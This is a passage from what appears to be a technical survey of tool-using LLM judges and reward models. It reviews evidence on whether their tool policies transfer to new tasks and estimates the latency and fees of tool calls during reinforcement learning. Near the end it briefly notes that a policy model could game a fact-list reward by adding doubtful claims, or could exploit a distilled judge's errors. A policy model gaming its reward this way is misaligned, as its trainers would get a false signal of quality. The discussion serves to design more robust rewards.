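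Switching the tool off would identify the judge that makes no calls, because its score wouldn't change. It wouldn't separate the other two, which would both lose four points. To tell them apart, researchers have to count calls and find out where the tool helps. A simple measure of selectivity is

$$S = P(\text{call}\mid\text{tool helps}) - P(\text{call}\mid\text{tool does not help})$$

This value is 1 for the judge that made 100 calls and 0 for the other two. Estimating it requires running each case repeatedly with and without the tool, as described earlier. Published tests of judges outside their training domains usually report only accuracy.

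### Themis on human preferences

Li and colleagues tested Themis on human preferences from HH-RLHF, first after training on TARA alone and again after tuning on 500 further examples.

| Model | TARA only | After tuning on 500 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reward model, BERT-Large | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| Plain reward model, Vicuna-7B | 35.8% | 65.8% |
| Themis, Vicuna-7B | 55.0% | 70.0% |

Before tuning, Themis leads the plain Vicuna model by 19 points, mainly because the plain model is far below chance. Reversing the plain model's verdicts would give 64.2% accuracy, well above Themis. The plain model evidently learned a preference from TARA, perhaps for a certain style of answer, that conflicts with the labels in HH-RLHF.

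Themis's 55.0% could easily be luck. Li and colleagues write that they selected 150 pairs, but seven of their eight percentages match a whole number of pairs out of 120, and only one does out of 150. If the total was 120, Themis got 66 right, and random guessing would do at least as well about one time in six. Themis also scored about 50% on unfamiliar pairs in the larger tests by You and colleagues and by Findeis and colleagues, described earlier.

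After tuning, Themis gives 84 correct verdicts and the plain model gives 79. With samples this small, the 4-point gap would have to be about 12 points to stand out clearly from chance. Tuning on the 500 examples also raised the plain model's score by 30 points, so most of either model's ability to judge these pairs came from the tuning.

In a larger experiment, Themis had a clearer lead over the plain Vicuna model, scoring 77.6% on HH-RLHF compared with 72.3%. This experiment doesn't test transfer, because Li and colleagues added 50,000 HH-RLHF examples to the training data. RAFT, a reward model without tools, scored 79.5% after training on more HH-RLHF data. Themis's lead over the plain model may not come from tool calls, because Themis also learns to write rationales and the plain model doesn't.

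### Themis on common misconceptions

The TruthfulQA result comes from a much larger sample of 817 multiple-choice questions. Themis scores each possible answer, and the highest-scoring one counts as its choice. It chose correctly on 36.8% of the questions, compared with 30.7% for the plain Vicuna model. That is about 50 more correct answers, too many to attribute to chance.

Li and colleagues emphasize that Themis also beats Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, which scored 29.5%. This comparison is weak evidence about tool use, because the plain Vicuna model, which has 7 billion parameters and no tools, beats Gopher too.

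Searching probably helped on some questions. When asked what CERN did in 2012, Themis searches Google for the discovery of the Higgs boson, finds a page that confirms it, and gives that answer the highest score. On a question about the trails that aircraft leave in the sky, it searches Google, which returns the explanation that they are condensed water vapor. It then searches Wikipedia, which returns the same explanation, so the second search was probably unnecessary.

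TruthfulQA is also fairly close to Themis's training data, since Wikipedia and Google items make up more than two thirds of TARA, so the result is better evidence of transfer to new factual questions than to a new type of task. Themis still chose the wrong answer on 63% of the questions, even though it could look up the facts.

On a set of trick questions translated from Chinese, Themis scored 73.3% and the plain model 68.0%. ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers, and some are easy to reject without a tool. For example, the wrong answer to whether gravity could power perpetual motion begins "Of course!" and recommends tying a string to a spinning top.

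### OpenReward on ordinary preference pairs

Hu and colleagues found that OpenReward scored slightly higher on average than the text-only RRM 7B on ordinary preference pairs. This lead comes entirely from PandaLM, where OpenReward scored 79.4% and RRM 7B scored 77.7%. On RewardBench, OpenReward was slightly behind (77.7% to 78.5%).

OpenReward's larger lead over another text-only judge, RM-R1, is doubtful. Hu and colleagues measured 68.3% on RewardBench for the RM-R1 model built on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Xu and colleagues measured 85.2% for what appears to be the same model, which would put it well ahead of OpenReward. They also measured a higher score for RRM 7B (82.2%) than Hu and colleagues did. The two groups may have used different prompts or different parts of the benchmark, but the ranking depends on the setup.

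OpenReward's training data hardly overlaps with RewardBench, whereas Hu and colleagues found substantial overlap for RM-R1 and for JudgeLRM, another text-only judge, which scored 74.5%. OpenReward's result is therefore less likely to come from familiarity with the test cases.

None of this shows that the search policy transferred. Hu and colleagues didn't run OpenReward on these benchmarks with search switched off, and they didn't include the untrained Qwen model it started from. There is also reason to expect needless searches, because every training pair came from a document in one of the searchable domains and the reward encouraged searching. OpenReward wasn't trained on cases where it is best not to search, such as most pairs about tone or safety.

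### Training on one type of task

Xu and colleagues trained judges on chat alone and on reasoning alone to test whether TIR-Judge needs its mixture of training tasks. These judges transferred poorly to the other tasks, and training on the mixture gave better results across tasks.

Xu and colleagues attribute this mainly to a shortage of prompts that call for tools. That explanation fits the judge trained on chat, where the standard TIR-Judge reward discourages calls, better than the judge trained on reasoning, since mathematics offers plenty of use for Python. The reasoning judge may have made needless calls in chat, or it may not have learned which chat replies people prefer. Call counts for each task would show which of these happened. If each run used only its own part of the data, the chat judge also had far fewer training examples.

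The mixture's success shows that one judge can learn several tool policies at once. It isn't itself evidence of transfer to new task types, because none of the types was new to that judge. The single-task judges' failures are more informative about transfer, because they suggest that a policy learned on one type of task doesn't automatically suit another.

The question-answering model SEM and the router from Wu and Lu, both described earlier, also lost all or nearly all of their advantage on unfamiliar data.

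### Requirements that code cannot check

Most of TIR-Judge's instruction-following examples have requirements that a program can verify, such as a word limit. IFBench also has many requirements that a program can't verify, such as a particular tone. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and format | Untrained, no tools | Untrained, Python | Distill | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, pairwise | 62.2 | 59.2 | 73.7 | 70.3 |
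| 8B, pairwise | 61.3 | 52.5 | 74.3 | 68.9 |
| 4B, pointwise | 56.2 | 44.1 | 65.8 | 65.9 |
| 8B, pointwise | 55.9 | 27.1 | 68.4 | 66.8 |

Training raised accuracy by 7.6 to 13.0 points over the same model without tools, in both formats and at both sizes. TIR-Judge also did much better than the 32-billion-parameter versions of RRM and RM-R1, which scored about 60%. Xu and colleagues call this strong generalization.

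The TIR-Judge results show a solid gain but don't separate requirements that code can check from those it can't. If half of the pairs depend on checkable requirements, a gain of about 15 points on those pairs alone would produce the entire 7.6-point pairwise improvement of the 8-billion-parameter TIR-Judge-Zero. The model might then be no better than before at judging tone. A proper test would report the two groups separately and count the tool calls in each, because a judge with a good tool policy would assess tone by reading the answers and would rarely write a program.

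### Factual claims without a search engine

RewardBench 2 shows how a judge whose only tool is Python handles a task where Python is of little use. In each case, the judge picks the best of several answers.

| Part of RewardBench 2 | TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | TIR-Judge-Distill 8B | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instruction following | 45.6% | 58.1% | 41.9% |
| Mathematics | 84.1% | 72.7% | 74.9% |
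| Factuality | 64.8% | 63.8% | 82.7% |
| Focus | 89.5% | 81.4% | 86.2% |
| Safety | 82.7% | 82.0% | 89.5% |

A search engine might narrow TIR-Judge's gap to Claude on factuality, but much of the gap probably reflects the knowledge each model acquired in training. Factuality scores for the other general models in the comparison range from 56.8% for GPT-4o to 82.9% for GPT-4.1, and the 4-billion-parameter TIR-Judge-Zero scores 5.5 points below the 8-billion-parameter version.

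The comparison has no untrained Qwen3 model, so these figures can't show whether training improved or harmed TIR-Judge's handling of facts. They also don't show how often it ran Python on factual questions. If it never did, its policy for calling tools would have transferred well despite its 64.8% score, because the right tool wasn't available.

### From judging images to answering questions about them

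The clearest evidence of transfer comes from ARM-Thinker. Ding and colleagues trained it to compare answers about images, then had it answer questions itself, with its tools on and off. They ran the same test on the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B. HR-Bench, like V\*, consists of questions about small details in large images. The table shows how many points the tools added or removed.

| Test | Task | Untrained model | ARM-Thinker |
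|---|---|---|---|
| ARMBench-VL | Judging | −1.8 | +5.4 |
| V\* | Answering | −25.1 | +4.2 |
| HR-Bench 4K | Answering | −9.0 | +3.5 |
| HR-Bench 8K | Answering | −12.8 | +3.2 |

Tools lowered the untrained model's scores on all four tests and raised ARM-Thinker's on all four, so what ARM-Thinker learned about cropping images while training as a judge also helped it answer questions. This comparison isolates the tool's effect, unlike the tests of Themis, TIR-Judge and OpenReward described above.

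The new task is still close to the old one, since the training pairs for cropping came from DeepEyes, a project that trains models to answer questions by zooming in on images. ARM-Thinker also keeps about two thirds of its improvement on the three answering tests when its tools are turned off. On V\*, for instance, it scores 82.2% without tools, compared with 75.4% for the untrained model.

ARM-Thinker's results on other kinds of task are weaker evidence about tool use. On the text-only RewardBench 2, its score rose from 47.1% to 59.6%. Few of its tools other than the text checks apply there, and the 40,000 general comparisons in its fine-tuning data may explain the gain. Training on image judgments doesn't guarantee such a result, since UnifiedReward, another reward model for images, scored 66.1% on VL-RewardBench but only 45.1% on RewardBench 2.

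ARM-Thinker also gained an average of 4.2 points on six tests of mathematical and logical reasoning with images, but more than three quarters of that gain came from two of them. Ding and colleagues suggest that judging answers taught the model to analyze logic and detect errors, which would be a transfer of reasoning rather than tool use.

### One judge in three verdict formats

Xu and colleagues trained TIR-Judge on pointwise, pairwise and listwise examples together, so its results in these formats don't show how well it would handle an unfamiliar one. The results show that a judge can perform very differently across formats. In the best-of-16 tests on AIME, and in similar tests on BigCodeBench and IFEval, the 8-billion-parameter Zero version of TIR-Judge chose from the same sets of answers in each format.

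| Test | Pointwise | Pairwise | Listwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, weaker policy models, problems solved of 120 | 28 | 52 | 44 |
| AIME, stronger policy models, problems solved of 120 | 97 | 96 | 94 |
| BigCodeBench | 40.8% | 42.8% | 39.9% |
| IFEval | 82.9% | 87.0% | 85.2% |

The pointwise judge solved only three more problems than a majority vote when choosing among the weaker models' AIME solutions, while the pairwise judge solved 27 more. The pointwise judge may have given many solutions the same top score, leaving a majority vote to decide among them. TIR-Judge was trained on equal numbers of pointwise and pairwise examples, so a lack of pointwise training can't explain the gap.

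The listwise results are weak evidence of some transfer between formats. Listwise examples make up less than 6% of the training data, yet the listwise judge came close to the pairwise one on most tests. But Xu and colleagues don't report how well the untrained model selects from a list, and they didn't test transfer directly by training a judge with one format left out.

ARM-Thinker may partly test whether tool use transfers to a new judging format. Ding and colleagues describe its training data as pairs of answers, while in the instruction-following part of ARMBench-VL the model judges a single response. If the training data contained no single-answer judgments, ARM-Thinker's large improvement on that part is a gain in a new format. However, the text checks may have made the format matter less, since each returns true or false for one answer.

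### Tools added or replaced after training

The main experiments on Themis, TIR-Judge, OpenReward and ARM-Thinker give each judge either the tools it trained with or no tools, so none tests a judge with a new tool. Ding and colleagues write that their design extends seamlessly to new tools, but they leave a broader set of tools for future work. Hu and colleagues plan to add code interpreters and web services to OpenReward. They started with search partly because the judge only has to write a query, which suggests that a new document collection would be easier to add than a new kind of program.

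ARM-Thinker's text checks come closest to a new tool. The judge used them successfully after reinforcement learning, although they were not part of that training. But they did appear in the fine-tuning data, and there is no score for the judge before reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether practice with cropping and page retrieval improved its use of the text checks.

Replacing a tool can make a learned policy for using it reduce accuracy, even if the new tool accepts the same requests. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time alone and trains with a search engine whose results favor the right answer 90% of the time. Following the results raises its accuracy by 20 percentage points. If the developer switches to an engine whose results favor the right answer only 60% of the time, a judge that keeps following them will be 10 points less accurate than if it didn't search.

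Research on models that carry out tasks or answer questions gives weaker, indirect evidence that models can adapt to new tools. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, a survey by Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), describes two relevant systems. Gorilla retrieves current documentation before it writes a call, so it can adjust when a tool's interface changes. NexusRaven works from tool descriptions and can use some tools it has not seen before. Both systems address how to write a correct call, but a judge also has to decide whether the call would improve its verdict and how far to trust the result. The survey still lists generalization across large numbers of tools as an unsolved problem.

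The same kind of test would be easy to run on a judge. A developer could give TIR-Judge a search engine, describe it in the prompt, and rerun RewardBench 2 without further training. If the tool policy transfers, the judge should search often on factual questions and rarely in mathematics, and its factuality score should rise above 64.8%. Running the same test on Qwen3-8B without judge training would show how much of that ability came from the training.

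## The cost of tool calls during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every answer the policy model samples, so a judge that is practical on a benchmark of a few thousand cases may be too slow or expensive as a reward model. Tool calls add more time and expense. You et al. note that costs compound when each check depends on the result of an earlier one, and that the delay limits the use of judges that call tools in reinforcement learning.

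### Where the time goes

A judge spends part of its time writing and part of it waiting for tools. If it makes $K_i$ calls while judging answer $i$, the judgment takes

$$T_i = \sum_{k=0}^{K_i} g_{ik} + \sum_{k=1}^{K_i} w_{ik}$$

where $w_{ik}$ is the wait for call $k$ and $g_{ik}$ is the writing time after that call. The writing before the first call is $g_{i0}$. In its ordinary form, GRPO updates the policy model only once it has all the rewards in the batch, so the slowest judgment holds up the update. If the hardware can run $W$ judgments at once, the judging in one training step takes at least

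$$\max\Big(\max_i T_i,\ \frac{1}{W}\sum_i T_i\Big)$$

More hardware lowers the second term but not the first.

The time a tool call takes depends on the tool. A short Python program on the same machine usually finishes in a fraction of a second, while a web search has to cross a network and may run into the provider's limits. Code execution and search were the most common tools in the 34 judges that You and colleagues examined.

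Occasional slow calls can lengthen a training step much more than they raise the average call time, because the step has to wait for the slowest judgment. Suppose a batch has 512 answers, and the judge makes three searches for each, one after another, at two seconds per search. If all 512 judgments run at once, searching adds six seconds to the step. Now suppose one search in 100 takes 30 seconds. The average search takes only 14% longer, but the batch contains 1,536 searches, so searching adds at least 34 seconds to nearly every step. Even if only one search in 1,000 is slow, 78% of steps will contain a slow search.

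The judging format also affects the number of judgments. With eight answers per question, a pointwise judge makes eight judgments, while a pairwise judge that compares every pair makes 28, or 56 if it checks both answer orders. For a batch of 64 questions, the pointwise judge makes 512 judgments and the pairwise judge makes 1,792 or 3,584.

### Grading 102,400 answers

In the training run by Zhao and colleagues described earlier, the policy model wrote eight answers to each of 64 questions per step, or 102,400 answers over 200 steps, and the reward model handled about 300,000 requests. Four eight-processor machines trained the policy model and a fifth ran the reward model, so grading used 20% of the hardware.

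The reward model, which calls no tools, needed about three requests per answer because it makes each check in a separate request and stops at the first failure. Better answers therefore take more requests to grade. On the 512 test questions, the scores before training correspond to about 2.7 requests per answer, and the scores after training to about 4. Hardware that is fast enough for grading at the start of a run may be too slow by the end.

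Suppose a judge had searched the web three times for each of the 102,400 answers, at two seconds per search. The 307,200 searches would take 171 hours one after another, or 40 minutes with 256 running at a time. Three searches in each of the 300,000 requests would total 900,000 and take 500 hours one after another, or about two hours with 256 running at a time.

These totals assume that no search is slow. The 307,200 searches would take 20 minutes if all 512 judgments in a step ran at once. If one search in 100 took 30 seconds, the total would rise to at least 1.9 hours.

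Running searches in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the fees. Every dollar a provider charges per thousand searches adds about $307 to the smaller example's cost and $900 to the larger one's.

Using a commercial model as the judge adds fees. Xu and colleagues estimate that they paid about $130 in Gemini-2.5-Flash fees to generate the 10,000 demonstrations for TIR-Judge-Distill. That is 1.3 cents per demonstration, or less per judgment if the estimate includes the trajectories they discarded. At 1.3 cents each, judging 102,400 answers would cost about $1,330.

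### What TIR-Judge costs to train and run

Training a small judge can cost less than that. Xu and colleagues give these figures for the 8-billion-parameter versions of TIR-Judge, trained on eight H100 processors:

| | TIR-Judge-Zero | TIR-Judge-Distill |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 2.5 hours | 1.0 hour |
| Rejection sampling | 3.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Reinforcement learning | 23.0 hours | 8.5 hours |
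| Processor cost | about $690 | about $210 |
| Teacher fees | $0 | about $130 |
| Total cost | about $690 | about $340 |

The two estimates seem to use different hourly prices. At the price of about $3 per processor-hour implied for Zero, the processors for Distill would cost about $260 instead of $210.

The time for rejection sampling also gives a rough idea of how fast the finished judge would be. In this stage, TIR-Judge-Zero writes four trajectories for each training prompt, or about 100,000 if it goes through the roughly 25,000 prompts once. If this takes 3.5 hours, it writes about eight trajectories per second, at less than a tenth of a cent each. At this speed, judging a step with 512 answers would take about a minute. The estimate is approximate because the prompts mix three judging formats and the 3.5 hours may cover more than one cycle.

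Xu and colleagues report that running Python adds no inference time, and that TIR-Judge is faster than the other judges they timed. This is plausible because a short program can replace a lot of writing, as it did with the two letters. A call saves time if the writing it replaces would take longer than writing the request and waiting for the result. At an assumed 50 tokens per second, a program that runs for a tenth of a second breaks even if it replaces five more tokens than its code contains. A two-second search has to replace 100 more tokens than its query contains, so the result for Python may not apply to judges that search.

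Xu and colleagues attribute TIR-Judge's speed to their fine-tuning data, which they selected to favor short trajectories with few tool calls. The comparison with other judges therefore reflects this selection as well as the use of Python. A text-only judge fine-tuned on its own shortest correct trajectories might also be fast. Timing such a judge against TIR-Judge would show how much time the tool adds or saves.

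### Reusing tool outputs

A cache stores each tool output and returns it when the judge makes the same call again. Many calls can repeat during reinforcement learning because the policy model answers each question several times. If the judge needed the same three searches for all eight answers to a question, a cache that lasted for one step would reduce the 307,200 searches to 38,400. The training set of Zhao and colleagues has only 2,624 questions, so the run uses each one about five times. A cache that lasted for the whole run could reduce the total to 7,872.

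The real saving from caching would be smaller, since the answers make different claims and the judge may word the same query in different ways. Caching is even less useful for Python when the program contains the text of the answer. Caching also makes errors more systematic, because every repeated search returns the stored page, even if a new search would have found a better one. For facts that change, such as prices, the developer has to decide when a stored output expires.

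A cache can also reduce the time the judge spends processing prompts. Zhao and colleagues' prompts put the retrieved documents before the answer, so for any one check, the prompts for all eight answers begin with the same text. A server that stores its intermediate results for that text can reuse them instead of processing the documents eight times.

Another way to avoid slow outside services is to build local copies. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this to train agents that carry out tasks. GPT-5 generated 1,000 simulated applications, such as shopping sites, for about $57 per 100. Each has a database and a set of tools that run as ordinary code. Training ran 1,024 separate copies at every step, which would be hard with live websites.

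These environments also simplify judging, because the judge gets evidence from outside the agent's record without calling a tool. A program compares the database before and after the agent's work, and the judge reads the results together with the record.

Local copies are less faithful to the real services. To save money, Wang and colleagues accepted errors in up to 10% of cases at each stage of generation. They left the final verdict to the judge because the checking programs can also fail. The judge can attribute a failure to the environment instead of the agent. Other local copies, such as OpenReward's 2018 Wikipedia, go out of date.

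### Continuing without the slowest judgments

The judge can start on each answer as soon as the policy model finishes it, without waiting for the rest of the batch. This doesn't change the rewards, but the judge needs its own hardware, which sits idle when no answers are ready.

Asynchronous training updates the policy model before all the judgments are finished. GRPO compares the eight answers to a question with one another, so it needs only that question's eight rewards. In the example where one search in 100 is slow, about 79% of questions have no slow search among their 24 searches. After six seconds of searching, about 50 of the 64 questions would be ready for an update, and the rest could wait for the next update.

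By then, the late answers come from a slightly older version of the policy model. The ratio $\rho$ in the training objective corrects for part of this difference, but the correction becomes less reliable as the delay grows. Discarding the late answers would avoid this problem, but long answers with many factual claims probably take longest to check, so the policy model would get less training on them.

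A time limit on each call prevents very long delays, but the developer has to decide what happens when a call exceeds it. If a timeout gives the answer a reward of 0, the policy model learns to avoid claims that are slow to check, much as it would with a judge that abstains.

### Making fewer calls

A limit on the number of calls also limits the time each judgment takes. TIR-Judge earns its full reward only with three calls or fewer, which should keep most of its judgments short. A strict limit works poorly for a judge that hasn't learned to plan around it. The prompted Gemini, for example, ran out of calls before finishing. Penalties for calls can reduce the average number without a strict limit, and checking only the differences between two answers avoids searching for claims they share.

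You et al. recommend a light check first, followed by tools, other agents or a person if the evidence is weak. Suppose a judge can settle 70% of answers by reading and searches only for the rest. The fees fall by 70%, but the delay per step hardly changes, because a batch of 512 answers will almost certainly include some that need all three searches. Calling tools only when uncertain therefore saves more money than time unless training is also asynchronous. This approach also depends on the judge estimating its own uncertainty accurately, which models often do poorly.

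A simple program can sometimes make the first check. *An Efficient Rubric-Based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests this on answers to 1,000 questions from HotpotQA. The program accepts an answer if it exactly matches the known one. A language model, called the verifier, then reads only the rejected answers, which can include correct answers in different words. The table gives F1 scores, measured against a larger model's verdicts.

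| Verifier | Verifier alone | Exact match first |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Trained 4-billion-parameter verifier | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Exact matching alone scores 0.82, higher than any verifier alone. Combining exact matching with a verifier saves model calls and makes the verdicts more accurate. When exact matching runs first, training the small verifier adds only 0.01 to the score. The method works because each question has a short known answer, which a new user request doesn't have.

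### Labeling answers before training

With an offline method such as DPO, the judge can finish labeling before the policy model's training begins. A slow search then delays only the label that depends on it, and a developer can retry failed calls or reuse the labels for several policy models.

Offline labeling saves time by removing the delays during training, not necessarily by requiring fewer judgments. RewardAgent scored 160,000 answers to label its DPO data, more than the 102,400 in Zhao and colleagues' run.

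The drawback is that the policy model changes during training while the labeled answers stay the same. If the model starts making a new kind of mistake, such as inventing sources, the labeled answers include no examples that would correct it. A developer can periodically collect and label new answers, which brings back some of the delay but pauses training far less often than judging answers at every step.

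### Searching in advance

Ma and colleagues keep the judging within reinforcement learning but do the searching beforehand. For each question, they collect a list of facts that a good answer should contain:

1. A search engine finds passages relevant to the question.
2. A language model uses each passage to write new queries, for example by replacing a name with a related one or changing the time period.
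3. The search continues until the new queries repeat earlier ones or return no new passages.
4. The language model extracts facts from the passages, removes irrelevant ones, merges duplicates and marks each remaining fact as "vital" or "okay".

During training, the verifier checks the answer against this list without calling any tools. The reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where the weight $w_i$ is 1 for a vital fact and 0.5 for an okay one. The value $v_i$ is 1 if the answer fully states the fact, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the list for a chemist has two vital facts and one okay fact. An answer that fully states one vital fact, partly states the other and omits the third earns $1.5/2.5 = 0.6$.

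Making these lists takes one to two hours per question on average. Working through the 3,000 questions from one of Ma and colleagues' datasets one at a time would take 3,000 to 6,000 hours. But the lists can be made in parallel, and each list can be reused for every later answer to the same question.

The reward counts only facts on the list, so it does not penalize false statements elsewhere in the answer, which a judge with live search could catch. A policy model could add doubtful claims in the hope of matching more of the list. Ma and colleagues consider lists of facts resistant to this kind of exploitation, but they had not yet used the verifier to train a policy model. A list can also become outdated, although the method discards passages from the wrong period when it builds the list.

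### Distilling the judge

A small model can also learn to reproduce a larger model's judgments. Ma and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter verifier on a larger model's labels and reasoning, first with fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. Its average F1 on long answers rose from 0.58 to 0.72, close to Qwen3-235B's 0.74.

Zhao and colleagues found that imitation alone may not be enough to train a reward model. Their 4-billion-parameter model first learned from Qwen3-32B, which judged 52.3% of the benchmark cases exactly right. Imitation brought the smaller model to 54.7%, and reinforcement learning on known labels raised it to 83.9%. The smaller model also writes 2,105 tokens per judgment, compared with its teacher's 2,870. If computation is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens written, each judgment takes about an eleventh as much computation,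 but the reinforcement learning took about 29 hours on 32 processors.

Neither of these small models had to replace live tool calls, because the evidence was already in the prompt. A developer could also train a model without tools on the verdicts of a judge that searches or runs code. Such a model would be fast but would have to answer from memory or from patterns in the text. It might learn that citations in a certain style are often false, but it couldn't look up a price that changed yesterday, and it would still have difficulty counting letters. TIR-Judge's text-only counterpart showed that good labels alone don't make up for a missing tool.

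A distilled model could still do most of the scoring if the original judge regularly checked a sample of its verdicts. With a 5% sample, the judge would check 5,120 of the 102,400 answers and make 15,360 searches instead of 307,200. If the two models' verdicts began to differ more often, the developer could pause training and collect new labels. The sample should include many high-scoring answers, because answers that exploit the distilled model's mistakes would be among them.
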